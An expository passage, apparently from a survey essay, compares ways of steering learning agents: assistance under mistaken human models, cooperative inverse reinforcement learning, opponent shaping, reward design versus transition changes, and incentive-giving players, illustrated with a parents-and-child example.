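A small invented example shows what is at stake. A car can use one of three lanes, and the human overestimates the risk of accidents in the faster ones:

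| Lane | Real value | Value according to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 |
| Middle | 8 | 5.5 |
| Slow | 6 | 6 |

Overriding the AI reduces the payoff by 1, so a human who takes over and moves to the slow lane expects 6 − 1 = 5. An AI that overlooks the human's error picks the fast lane. The human thinks this lane is worth 4 and takes over, so the two end up with 5. If the AI had adopted the human's mistaken model, it would have picked the slow lane, and they would have had 6. An AI that knows the human's model picks the middle lane, which the human dislikes but tolerates, and they get 8. If overriding reduced the payoff by 3, the human would accept the fast lane, and they would get the full 10.

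The simulations had the same elements on a larger scale, with 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.95. In one, a car drives on a highway where faster lanes are riskier, and the human overestimates the probability of an accident by a factor of up to 50. In the other, the two parties look for food on a five-by-five grid while maintaining a shelter that may collapse. The human overestimates the chance that things go wrong and particularly distrusts diagonal moves.

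The simulations compared three versions of the steering AI. The first could randomise, the second could not, and the third took the best single-step policy from the second version's first 25 steps and used it throughout. They also included a naive AI that assumed the human's model was correct, a case where both parties acted on the human's mistaken model with no penalty for overriding, and an ideal case where both had the correct model.

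All three steering versions did considerably better than both the naive AI and two parties who shared the human's mistake. The version that could randomise did slightly better than the other two, which were about equal, so a fixed policy seems to lose little in these environments. When the penalty for overriding was small, the naive AI did worse than the shared mistake. As in the example with the lanes, the human kept taking over, incurring the penalty each time to reach a result that the shared mistake gave without one. When the penalty was large, the human tolerated more, and every arrangement except the shared mistake came closer to the ideal.

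A research group that includes one of the paper's co-authors draws a general conclusion in Saarland Informatics Campus' *Research Spotlight* that making one party's model more accurate can worsen the joint result, unless that party allows for the other's errors. The simulations support this as a possibility, but they don't show how often it happens with people, because the simulated human was a program that responded optimally to a fixed wrong model, and the steering AI knew that model exactly.

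*Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, relaxes the last condition. It reports that the helper could be useful without accurate beliefs about the human's model. This is plausible, since a rough idea often leads to the same action. Parents who think the child expects to climb the gate 40% of the time, when it expects 30%, would lock the gate a little more often than they need to, and the child would still go home.

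More recent work tries to infer the mistaken beliefs from behaviour. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who plans well but forgets. Such a person may look for their phone in odd places, for example, because they misremember where they last used it. The observer considers many possible rates of forgetting and, for each rate, many possible versions of what the person now remembers. After every action, it gives more weight to the combinations that would have made that action likely. The method recovered the true rate of forgetting in fewer than 100 steps in a simulated maze, where the person had to remember an object seen at the start to choose the correct arm at the end. An assistant could then learn to give direct advice to a very forgetful user and only a reminder to a less forgetful one.

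This kind of inference would supply the information that the 2017 steering AI had to be given in advance. But Zhu and colleagues assume that the observer is given how the environment works and what form the forgetting takes, so it only has to infer how strong the forgetting is. These experiments also used simulated users.

### Actions that reveal the reward

In a multi-view decision process, both parties know the reward but disagree about how the world works. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a human and a robot agree about how the world works and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines it. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ. Both see the state and each other's actions at every step, so the human's actions change the world and also give the robot evidence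 about θ.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the observed agent acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a human who wants to be understood should sometimes act differently when watched. In their example, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1, and the robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely.

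Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, their output is worth 1. The robot takes this as a sign that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gives up 0.02 of their own output and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

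Once both sides understand this, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. If both sides make only staples, the total is worth (2 + 90) · (1 − θ). If both split evenly, the total is worth 1 + 50 = 51 for any θ. The two totals are equal when 1 − θ = 51/92, which gives the lower limit of θ = 41/92.

The human with the paperclips and the robot receive the same reward, so the human has no reason to mislead the robot, unlike a child who refuses a snack in the hope of a larger one. The human's distorted behaviour therefore makes the robot's conclusions more useful.

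Finding the best pair of policies is easier than in most games with hidden information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the problem reduces to a POMDP with a single decision-maker. Each POMDP state combines a state of the world with a value of θ, so 20 world states and 10 values of θ give 200 POMDP states. The robot needs to remember only the current world state and its probabilities for θ, however long the history. The problem can still be very large, because at every step the decision-maker has to choose a rule that specifies the human's action for each value of θ. With 5 actions and 10 values of θ, there are 5^10 such rules, almost ten million. The approach also assumes that the human and the robot agree on their policies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality.

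They therefore propose a simpler rule for demonstrations. The human weighs the reward collected during the demonstration against how closely the path resembles what the true reward would produce on average. They tested the rule on a grid where some areas are better than others. A demonstrator who only maximised reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. One who followed the rule visited several good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards at each of two levels of difficulty, the robot did significantly better after demonstrations that followed the rule.

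The robot learned best when it assumed that the human was fairly good at maximising reward but not perfect. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that assumes perfection faces the usual problem that many rewards fit the same path. As in the highway simulations, a program played the human, so the experiment shows that instructive demonstrations work better but not whether people give them.

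### Shaping what the other party learns

The followers considered so far know the leader's policy. If a child instead learns from experience what the park is like, its parents can also steer it through their own actions, because those actions determine what it experiences. Game theorists and machine learning researchers call this opponent shaping, where a player chooses its moves partly for their effect on what a learning opponent will learn.

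Suppose the child keeps an estimate of what each route is worth, starting at 1.35 for the park and 0.81 for home, and always takes the route with the higher estimate. After each trip, it moves that route's estimate 20% of the way towards the reward it got. If the parents lock the gate on the first three afternoons, the estimate for the park falls to 1.08, then 0.86, then 0.69. This is below the estimate for home, so the child goes home on the fourth afternoon. The parents can then leave the gate open permanently, because the child no longer goes to the park and won't learn that the gate is open. A follower who knew the parents' policy would go back to the park once they locked the gate less than 40% of the time.

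This kind of influence can be fragile. If the child tries the park once more out of curiosity and finds it open, its estimate for the park rises to 0.82, just above the 0.81 for home, and it goes back to the park the next day. The parents would have to lock the gate now and then, and they would need to know how the child learns in order to judge how often. A child who moved its estimate only 5% of the way toward each new outcome would need ten locked afternoons before it changed its route.

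A well-known method of this kind is LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. A LOLA player predicts how its policy will affect its opponent's next learning step and adjusts the policy accordingly. Foerster and colleagues tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Ordinary learners ended up defecting, but two LOLA players learned to return cooperation for cooperation, since each had a reason to teach the other that defection leads to lower rewards.

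A leader may also only adapt to a changing partner. The research group at the Saarland Informatics Campus describes a learning procedure for an AI whose human partner gradually changes behaviour, for instance while getting used to the AI. The procedure has a guarantee on the joint result as long as the partner's behaviour doesn't change abruptly. Without this condition, the same guarantee would require solving a computationally intractable problem. The child at the school gate violates the condition. Its estimates change gradually, but it goes to the park every day until the third locked afternoon and then stops going altogether.

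## How changing rewards differs from acting alongside the agent

Either a snack or a locked gate can get the child to go home. Dimitrakakis and colleagues distinguish two ways of influencing another agent. In environment design, the designer looks for a good modification of the second agent's reward function, while in their own model, the leader acts in the same environment as the follower. David Parkes, who wrote the 2008 papers with Zhang, is one of Dimitrakakis's co-authors.

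### What changes for the agent

In the simplest case, both methods leave the agent with an MDP to solve. A designer who changes rewards replaces the reward R with R + Δ and keeps the transition probabilities P. *Reward Advancement* (2019) uses the same form and gives bonuses for ride-hailing drivers and fare discounts for passengers as examples.

In a shared environment, the next state depends on what both parties do. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) uses the standard notation, in which the transition probabilities take the leader's action a and the follower's action b as separate inputs. Once the leader commits to a policy π₁ that depends only on the current state, the follower can average over the leader's actions:

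P′(s, b, s′) = Σ π₁(a|s) · P(s, a, b, s′)

The follower then plans with P′ and its old reward R. *Stackelberg POMDP* describes the same step for games with any number of players. Fixing some players' policies creates a new game for the others, whose transitions already include the fixed players' actions. For example, if the parents lock the gate with probability p, the child faces an MDP in which heading for the park succeeds with probability 1 − p.

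The leader's commitment can also change the follower's expected reward, if that reward depends on the leader's action. In the game where the leader tosses a coin to choose between up and down, there are no later states, so the commitment influences the follower only through its expected reward. But the leader can only change the probabilities of payoffs already in the game, while a designer can add new rewards.

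If the commitment depends on past events, as the threat to cancel television after the doorbell has rung does, the follower's problem is no longer an MDP on the original states.

### Who bears the cost

A designer who may only add rewards cannot make a single agent worse off, provided the agent plans correctly. Write V(π; R) for the value of policy π under reward R, π₀ for the agent's policy before the offer and π_Δ for its policy afterwards. Then

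V(π_Δ; R + Δ) ≥ V(π₀; R + Δ) = V(π₀; R) + V(π₀; Δ) ≥ V(π₀; R)

The first inequality holds because π_Δ is optimal once the offer is in place, and the second because Δ is never negative. The child can always ignore the snack and go to the park as before. This counts the snack as part of the child's reward. Under its original rewards alone, the child loses 0.54 by walking home, and the snack has to make up for that loss.

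Locking the gate makes the park less attractive, so the child's value falls from 1.35 to 0.81. A snack makes the walk more attractive instead, and the parents provide the 0.54 difference between the routes that the child would lose with a lock. The table uses the same figures for the parents as before (2.43 if the child goes home, −0.9 if it goes to the park, and 0.1 for the trouble of locking) and assumes that a snack costs them what it is worth to the child. All values are at the school gate, and the parents must slightly exceed the payments and locking probabilities shown.

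| What the parents do | The child goes | Child's value | Parents' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | to the park | 1.35 | −0.90 |
| Pay 0.54 | home | 1.35 | 1.89 |
| Lock the gate on 40% of afternoons | home | 0.81 | 2.39 |
| Lock it on 20% and pay 0.27 | home | 1.08 | 2.14 |
| Threaten a scolding at the park | home | 0.81 | 2.43 |

Paying and locking have nearly the same total, 3.24 and 3.20, and differ only by the effort of locking. The parents prefer the lock by 0.50, while the child prefers the snack by 0.54. The parents can also combine the two methods, as in the fourth row. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) gives a general method for choosing changes to rewards and transitions together.

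The scolding changes only the child's reward, but it hurts the child as much as the lock does, so the ban on punishments is what protects the child. A change to the transitions can be harmless. If the parents open a footpath from school to home and leave the other routes unchanged, the child can still follow its old policy and get 1.35, so the same proof applies.

The proof doesn't cover an agent with mistaken beliefs, such as the child who expects to collect a snack at home and ends up at a friend's house. It also doesn't cover several agents who affect one another. Suppose two siblings get 3 each from playing a board game together. If only one watches television, the watcher gets 2.9 and the other gets 0. If both watch, each gets 1. Playing together is an equilibrium. If someone pays each sibling 0.2 for watching television, watching is better for each of them whatever the other does. They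 end up with 1.2 each instead of 3, even though the payment only added to their rewards.

### Changing the transitions from outside

Some designers change the environment's transitions without acting in it as players. In *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues describe a teacher who does this without changing the learner's reward. Their example is a child learning to ride a bicycle. Promising sweets makes the child try harder but doesn't make riding easier to learn. Stabilisers change how the bicycle responds, and the parent can raise them gradually.

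They also describe a behaviour that a designer cannot produce by adding rewards to states. The learner moves around a two-by-two grid and can stay where it is. The goal is in the lower right, and the teacher wants a learner in the lower left to take the long way round, through the upper left and upper right. For the learner to keep moving along this route, the upper right must be worth more than the upper left, and the lower right more than the upper right. The lower right is then worth more than the upper left, so a learner in the lower left goes straight to the goal.

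The teacher succeeded by changing what happened when the learner tried to move. A designer who could reward moves as well as squares would also succeed, so this example shows the same limitation as the example of the flat with two rooms.

On a larger grid of 16 squares, Rabinovich and colleagues measured the teacher's effort by comparing how the learner actually moved with how a learner following the target policy would move in the unaltered grid. Helping the learner find its own best route in three rounds of learning instead of four took 2.15 units of effort. Getting it to avoid the centre, against its interests, took 7.17 units, and the teacher's changes resembled a hole in the centre that the learner would have struggled to leave. These figures come from one small grid, but they fit the general pattern that steering an agent against its interests takes more effort than helping it.

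*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) compares changes to rewards with changes to transitions more generally. An attacker tampers with the environment of a learning system that maximises its average reward per step over unlimited time. The attacker's goal is to make a target policy beat every other policy by a margin of ε. The attacker may raise or lower the reward for any state-action pair, so it has more freedom than a designer who can only add rewards.

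They prove that an attacker who changes rewards can always succeed, while one who changes transitions may fail, most obviously when the agent gets the same reward everywhere. Changing transitions can't help in that case because every policy has the same average reward whatever the transitions are. A small added reward would be enough to make the agent prefer one policy.

Rakhsha and colleagues also give a condition under which changing the transitions works. The attacker leaves the target actions alone and redirects each unwanted action towards the state that is worst for an agent following the target policy. This succeeds if the agent's expected loss from ending up there is greater than its immediate gain from the unwanted action. A locked gate works in the same way, because a trip to the park then leads to an afternoon with no reward. But if the child got a reward of 1 just for setting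 off for the park, it would still go even if the gate were always locked, because the walk home is worth only 0.81.

Changes to transitions are also harder to compute. If only the rewards change, the designer knows how often each policy visits each state, so the constraints are linear, as in the designer's program for a single target policy. If the transitions change, the designer must solve for these frequencies too. The resulting problem is generally non-convex, so a solver may return a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. For a chain of 100 states, Rakhsha and colleagues needed 0.8 seconds to find the reward changes and 157 seconds to approximate the best transition changes.

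The problem is much easier to solve if the attacker doesn't change the transitions of the target actions. It then splits into a small convex problem for each unwanted action in each state, and the whole calculation took 1.2 seconds. The parents' lock meets this restriction because it affects the trip to the park but not the walk home. But the attacker may have to make larger changes than it would without the restriction.

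A leader has less freedom than this attacker because it can produce only the transitions that its own actions allow. Its policy also affects how often the follower visits each state, so the same products of unknowns appear. For a single target policy, added rewards are clearly easier to compute than a leader's policy. This advantage disappears when the designer wants the best behaviour achievable within a capped reward budget, because that problem is NP-hard, as is finding the leader's best commitment.

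### What the steering party has to know

The parents need to know the difference in value between the two routes, measured in snacks, to set a payment, but only the ratio of the two values to set a locking probability. If all the child's rewards were ten times larger, the payment would have to exceed 5.4, but the locking probability would stay the same. A leader whose follower plans perfectly therefore doesn't need to know the scale of the follower's reward, whereas a designer does.

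But the leader needs other information that a designer doesn't. Unknown shaping terms don't affect the payment, but they can mislead parents who lock the gate. The parents also need to know how the child thinks the gate works, because a child who expects to climb it will respond less to the lock.

A helper who wants the agent to succeed may need to know much less. In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021) trained a helper to open a shortcut for an agent on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent was trying to reach one of four goals, and an L-shaped wall often blocked its way. The helper saw the first four steps of four earlier trips by the same agent on different layouts. It then saw a new layout and decided whether to open a gap in the wall, with a small penalty for doing so.

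The helper did not work out the agent's reward function. It learned to group agents by how they moved, and the groups turned out to match their goals. The average returns, where higher is better, were:

| Helper | Average return |
|---|---|
| Never opens the wall | −5.85 |
| Always opens the wall | −5.19 |
| Decides without having watched the agent | −4.82 |
| Decides after watching the agent | −4.66 |
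| Same, with earlier practice at predicting agents' moves | −4.59 |
| Knows the agent's goal | −4.48 |

By watching the agent, the helper learned with practice to get about two thirds of the benefit of knowing its goal. The helper only had to tell four goals apart, which is much easier than estimating how much an agent values one thing relative to another, such as how many snacks an afternoon in the park is worth to it. Mistakes also did little harm, because opening a gap in the wall gives a competent planner another route without removing any.

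Keurulainen and colleagues contrast their model with that of Dimitrakakis and colleagues because the agent in their own model doesn't know that the helper exists. The helper changes the transitions, as a leader does, but it acts once before the agent sets off, as a designer might. It doesn't need to predict how the agent will respond to a commitment, because the agent just finds the wall open or closed.

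### Keeping a promise and keeping a threat

Both the snack and the lock require the child to believe its parents. The parents could save money by withholding the snack once the child is home, or save effort by leaving the gate unlocked once the child reliably goes home. The child would notice a missing snack the same afternoon, but it wouldn't notice an unlocked gate, because a child who always goes home never sees the gate. Parents who rely on the lock may therefore need another way to convince the child, such as a neighbour who tells the child whether the gate is locked.

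The leader may also have to randomise, which makes its commitment still harder to check. The child can't tell from one open gate whether the parents have stopped locking it or are just leaving it open that day, as they do on 60% of afternoons. But the parents gain little by randomising, since they would still get 2.33 instead of 2.39 if they always locked the gate. The child could then check the lock on any afternoon.

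A payment can be a fixed sum that the child sees in advance. But the smallest payment and the lowest locking probability that work both leave the child almost indifferent, so either method fails if the parents add no margin and slightly misjudge the child.

### Players who reward each other

The designer in the 2008 papers is outside the agent's environment, but players inside an environment can also reward one another. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives each player a policy, which chooses its actions, and an incentive function, which sets how much reward it gives the other players for theirs. Each player learns from the sum of its own reward and the rewards the others give it, so the incentive function plays the role of Δ.

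One of their games shows why players might want to pay each other. Two players are in a room with a lever and a door. A player who leaves through the door gets 10, but the door opens only while the other player pulls the lever, and whoever pulls it loses 1. Neither wants to pull the lever for nothing, but a payment of slightly more than 1 makes pulling it worthwhile and still leaves the player who exits with almost 9.

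One approach is to add "give a reward" to the actions a player can take and let an ordinary learning algorithm work out when to use it. Lupu and Precup had studied such gifts, and Yang and colleagues report that the gifts improved cooperation during some phases of training. But an ordinary algorithm favours actions that increase the player's reward within the current episode of play, while a recipient usually changes its behaviour only after learning from many episodes. The algorithm therefore registers the giver's loss immediately but may never link the gift to its later benefit.

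Yang and colleagues' method takes this delay into account. The players play an episode, the recipients update their policies using the rewards they received, and everyone plays again. Each giver then works out how a slightly different incentive would have changed the recipients' update, and how that change would have affected the giver's own reward. It adjusts its incentive function to increase that reward, minus a penalty for the incentives it gave.

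In 20 runs of the game, players with this method came close to the best possible joint reward, which is 9 for two players and 8 for three. Players who couldn't reward each other never cooperated and ended up with negative totals. When giving a reward was an ordinary action, players succeeded in some runs and failed in others, as did LOLA players with the same extra action. In a harder game, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, one player specialised in cleaning and the other collected the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

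Yang and colleagues contrast their method with LOLA in almost the same terms that Dimitrakakis and colleagues use for environment design. A LOLA player influences others through actions that change the state. In Yang and colleagues' method, a player influences others directly through their rewards, so it doesn't have to give up a good action to teach them. For example, parents can promise a snack while cooking dinner at home, but they can't cook dinner at home if they have to stand at the park gate to keep it shut.

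When one player can both give incentives and act in the shared environment, the no-harm proof no longer rules out harm to the recipient. The proof holds everything but the incentive fixed, while the player giving it may change its own actions at the same time. Yang and colleagues paired a player who could give incentives with an ordinary learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The first player taught the learner to cooperate and then defected. Their joint reward was about −3, compared with about −2 when both players could give incentives. Yang and colleagues say that how to prevent players from using incentives to exploit others is still an open question. They also assume that nobody can refuse an incentive.

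A toll gate combines the two kinds of influence differently. Suppose the park charges an entrance fee and turns away anyone who doesn't pay. The barrier changes the transitions, and the fee lowers the reward of going in. If the fee is above 0.6, the child goes home and gets 0.81, as it does when the gate is locked. If the fee is 0.3, the child still goes to the park and gets 0.9 × (1.5 − 0.3) = 1.08. Locking the gate on 20% of afternoons would also leave the child with 1.08, but nobody would receive the 0.27 it lost. With the fee, the park receives that amount.

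### Whether the difference is only one of modelling

The toll gate example suggests that the distinction may depend on how we formulate the problem. Rabinovich and colleagues concede that the formal difference between teaching by incentives and by changed dynamics may be a matter of convenience.

A payment is easy to rewrite as a leader's action. The parents become a player whose only actions are to put a snack on the table or leave the table empty. The state "home" is split into two states, "home with a snack", worth 2 to the child, and "home without a snack", worth 1. The child's reward function then stays fixed. The parents' promise affects only which of the two states the child reaches, so the payment has become a change to the transitions.

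We can also treat an environment as a player. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017) do this for any MDP in *Learning to Design Games*, which studies how to design mazes that are hard for a given agent. The new player observes the agent's state and action, then chooses the next state, so its policy is the MDP's transition probabilities. They prove that both descriptions assign the same probability to every sequence of events and give the same expected return.

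They still see a difference in timing, because the environment's designer decides once per episode and a player decides at every step. But a leader that commits to a policy also makes all its decisions before the follower moves, which removes much of this difference.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can convert any two-player stochastic game into a multi-view decision process. Even if the players want different things in the original game, they want the same thing in the converted one and disagree only about how the world works.

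A small example shows how this is possible. The child gets 1.5 at the park and 1 at home, while the parents get −1 and 3. Suppose instead that every day has either a good ending, worth 3 to everyone, or a bad one, worth −1 to everyone, and that the two sides disagree about where each route leads:

| Destination | Chance of a good ending, according to the child | Chance of a good ending, according to the parents |
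|---|---|---|
| Park | 62.5% | 0% |
| Home | 50% | 100% |

By the child's estimates, the park is worth 0.625 × 3 − 0.375 × 1 = 1.5 and home is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. By the parents' estimates, the park is worth −1 and home is worth 3. These values are the same as before, so the child still goes to the park.

As the objection says, the labels "changes R" and "changes P" don't by themselves identify a difference in the world. But converting one description into the other preserves the constraints on what each party can do. In the version with two home states, the parents can still only improve what the child finds at home, within a budget. In either notation, we can compare the value of the agent's old policy before and after the intervention. A snack or a footpath never lowers this value, while a lock, a toll or a threatened scolding does.

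What the parents give up and what each party needs to know also stay the same under either description. If the child goes home for a snack, the parents have one snack fewer, whether the snack is modeled as a reward or as part of a state. Parents who put snacks on the table as "players" must still find out how many snacks the park is worth to their child, and parents who lock the gate must still know what the child expects to find there.

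Converting the game into a multi-view decision process loses the distinction between an agent that is mistaken and one that has different preferences, which matters to a helper. The leader's model is correct by definition in such a process, so in the converted example the child is wrong about the park and parents help it by locking the gate. In the original game, the child likes the park and loses 0.54. The child behaves identically in both, so parents can't tell from its choices alone whether they are correcting a mistake or overriding a preference.
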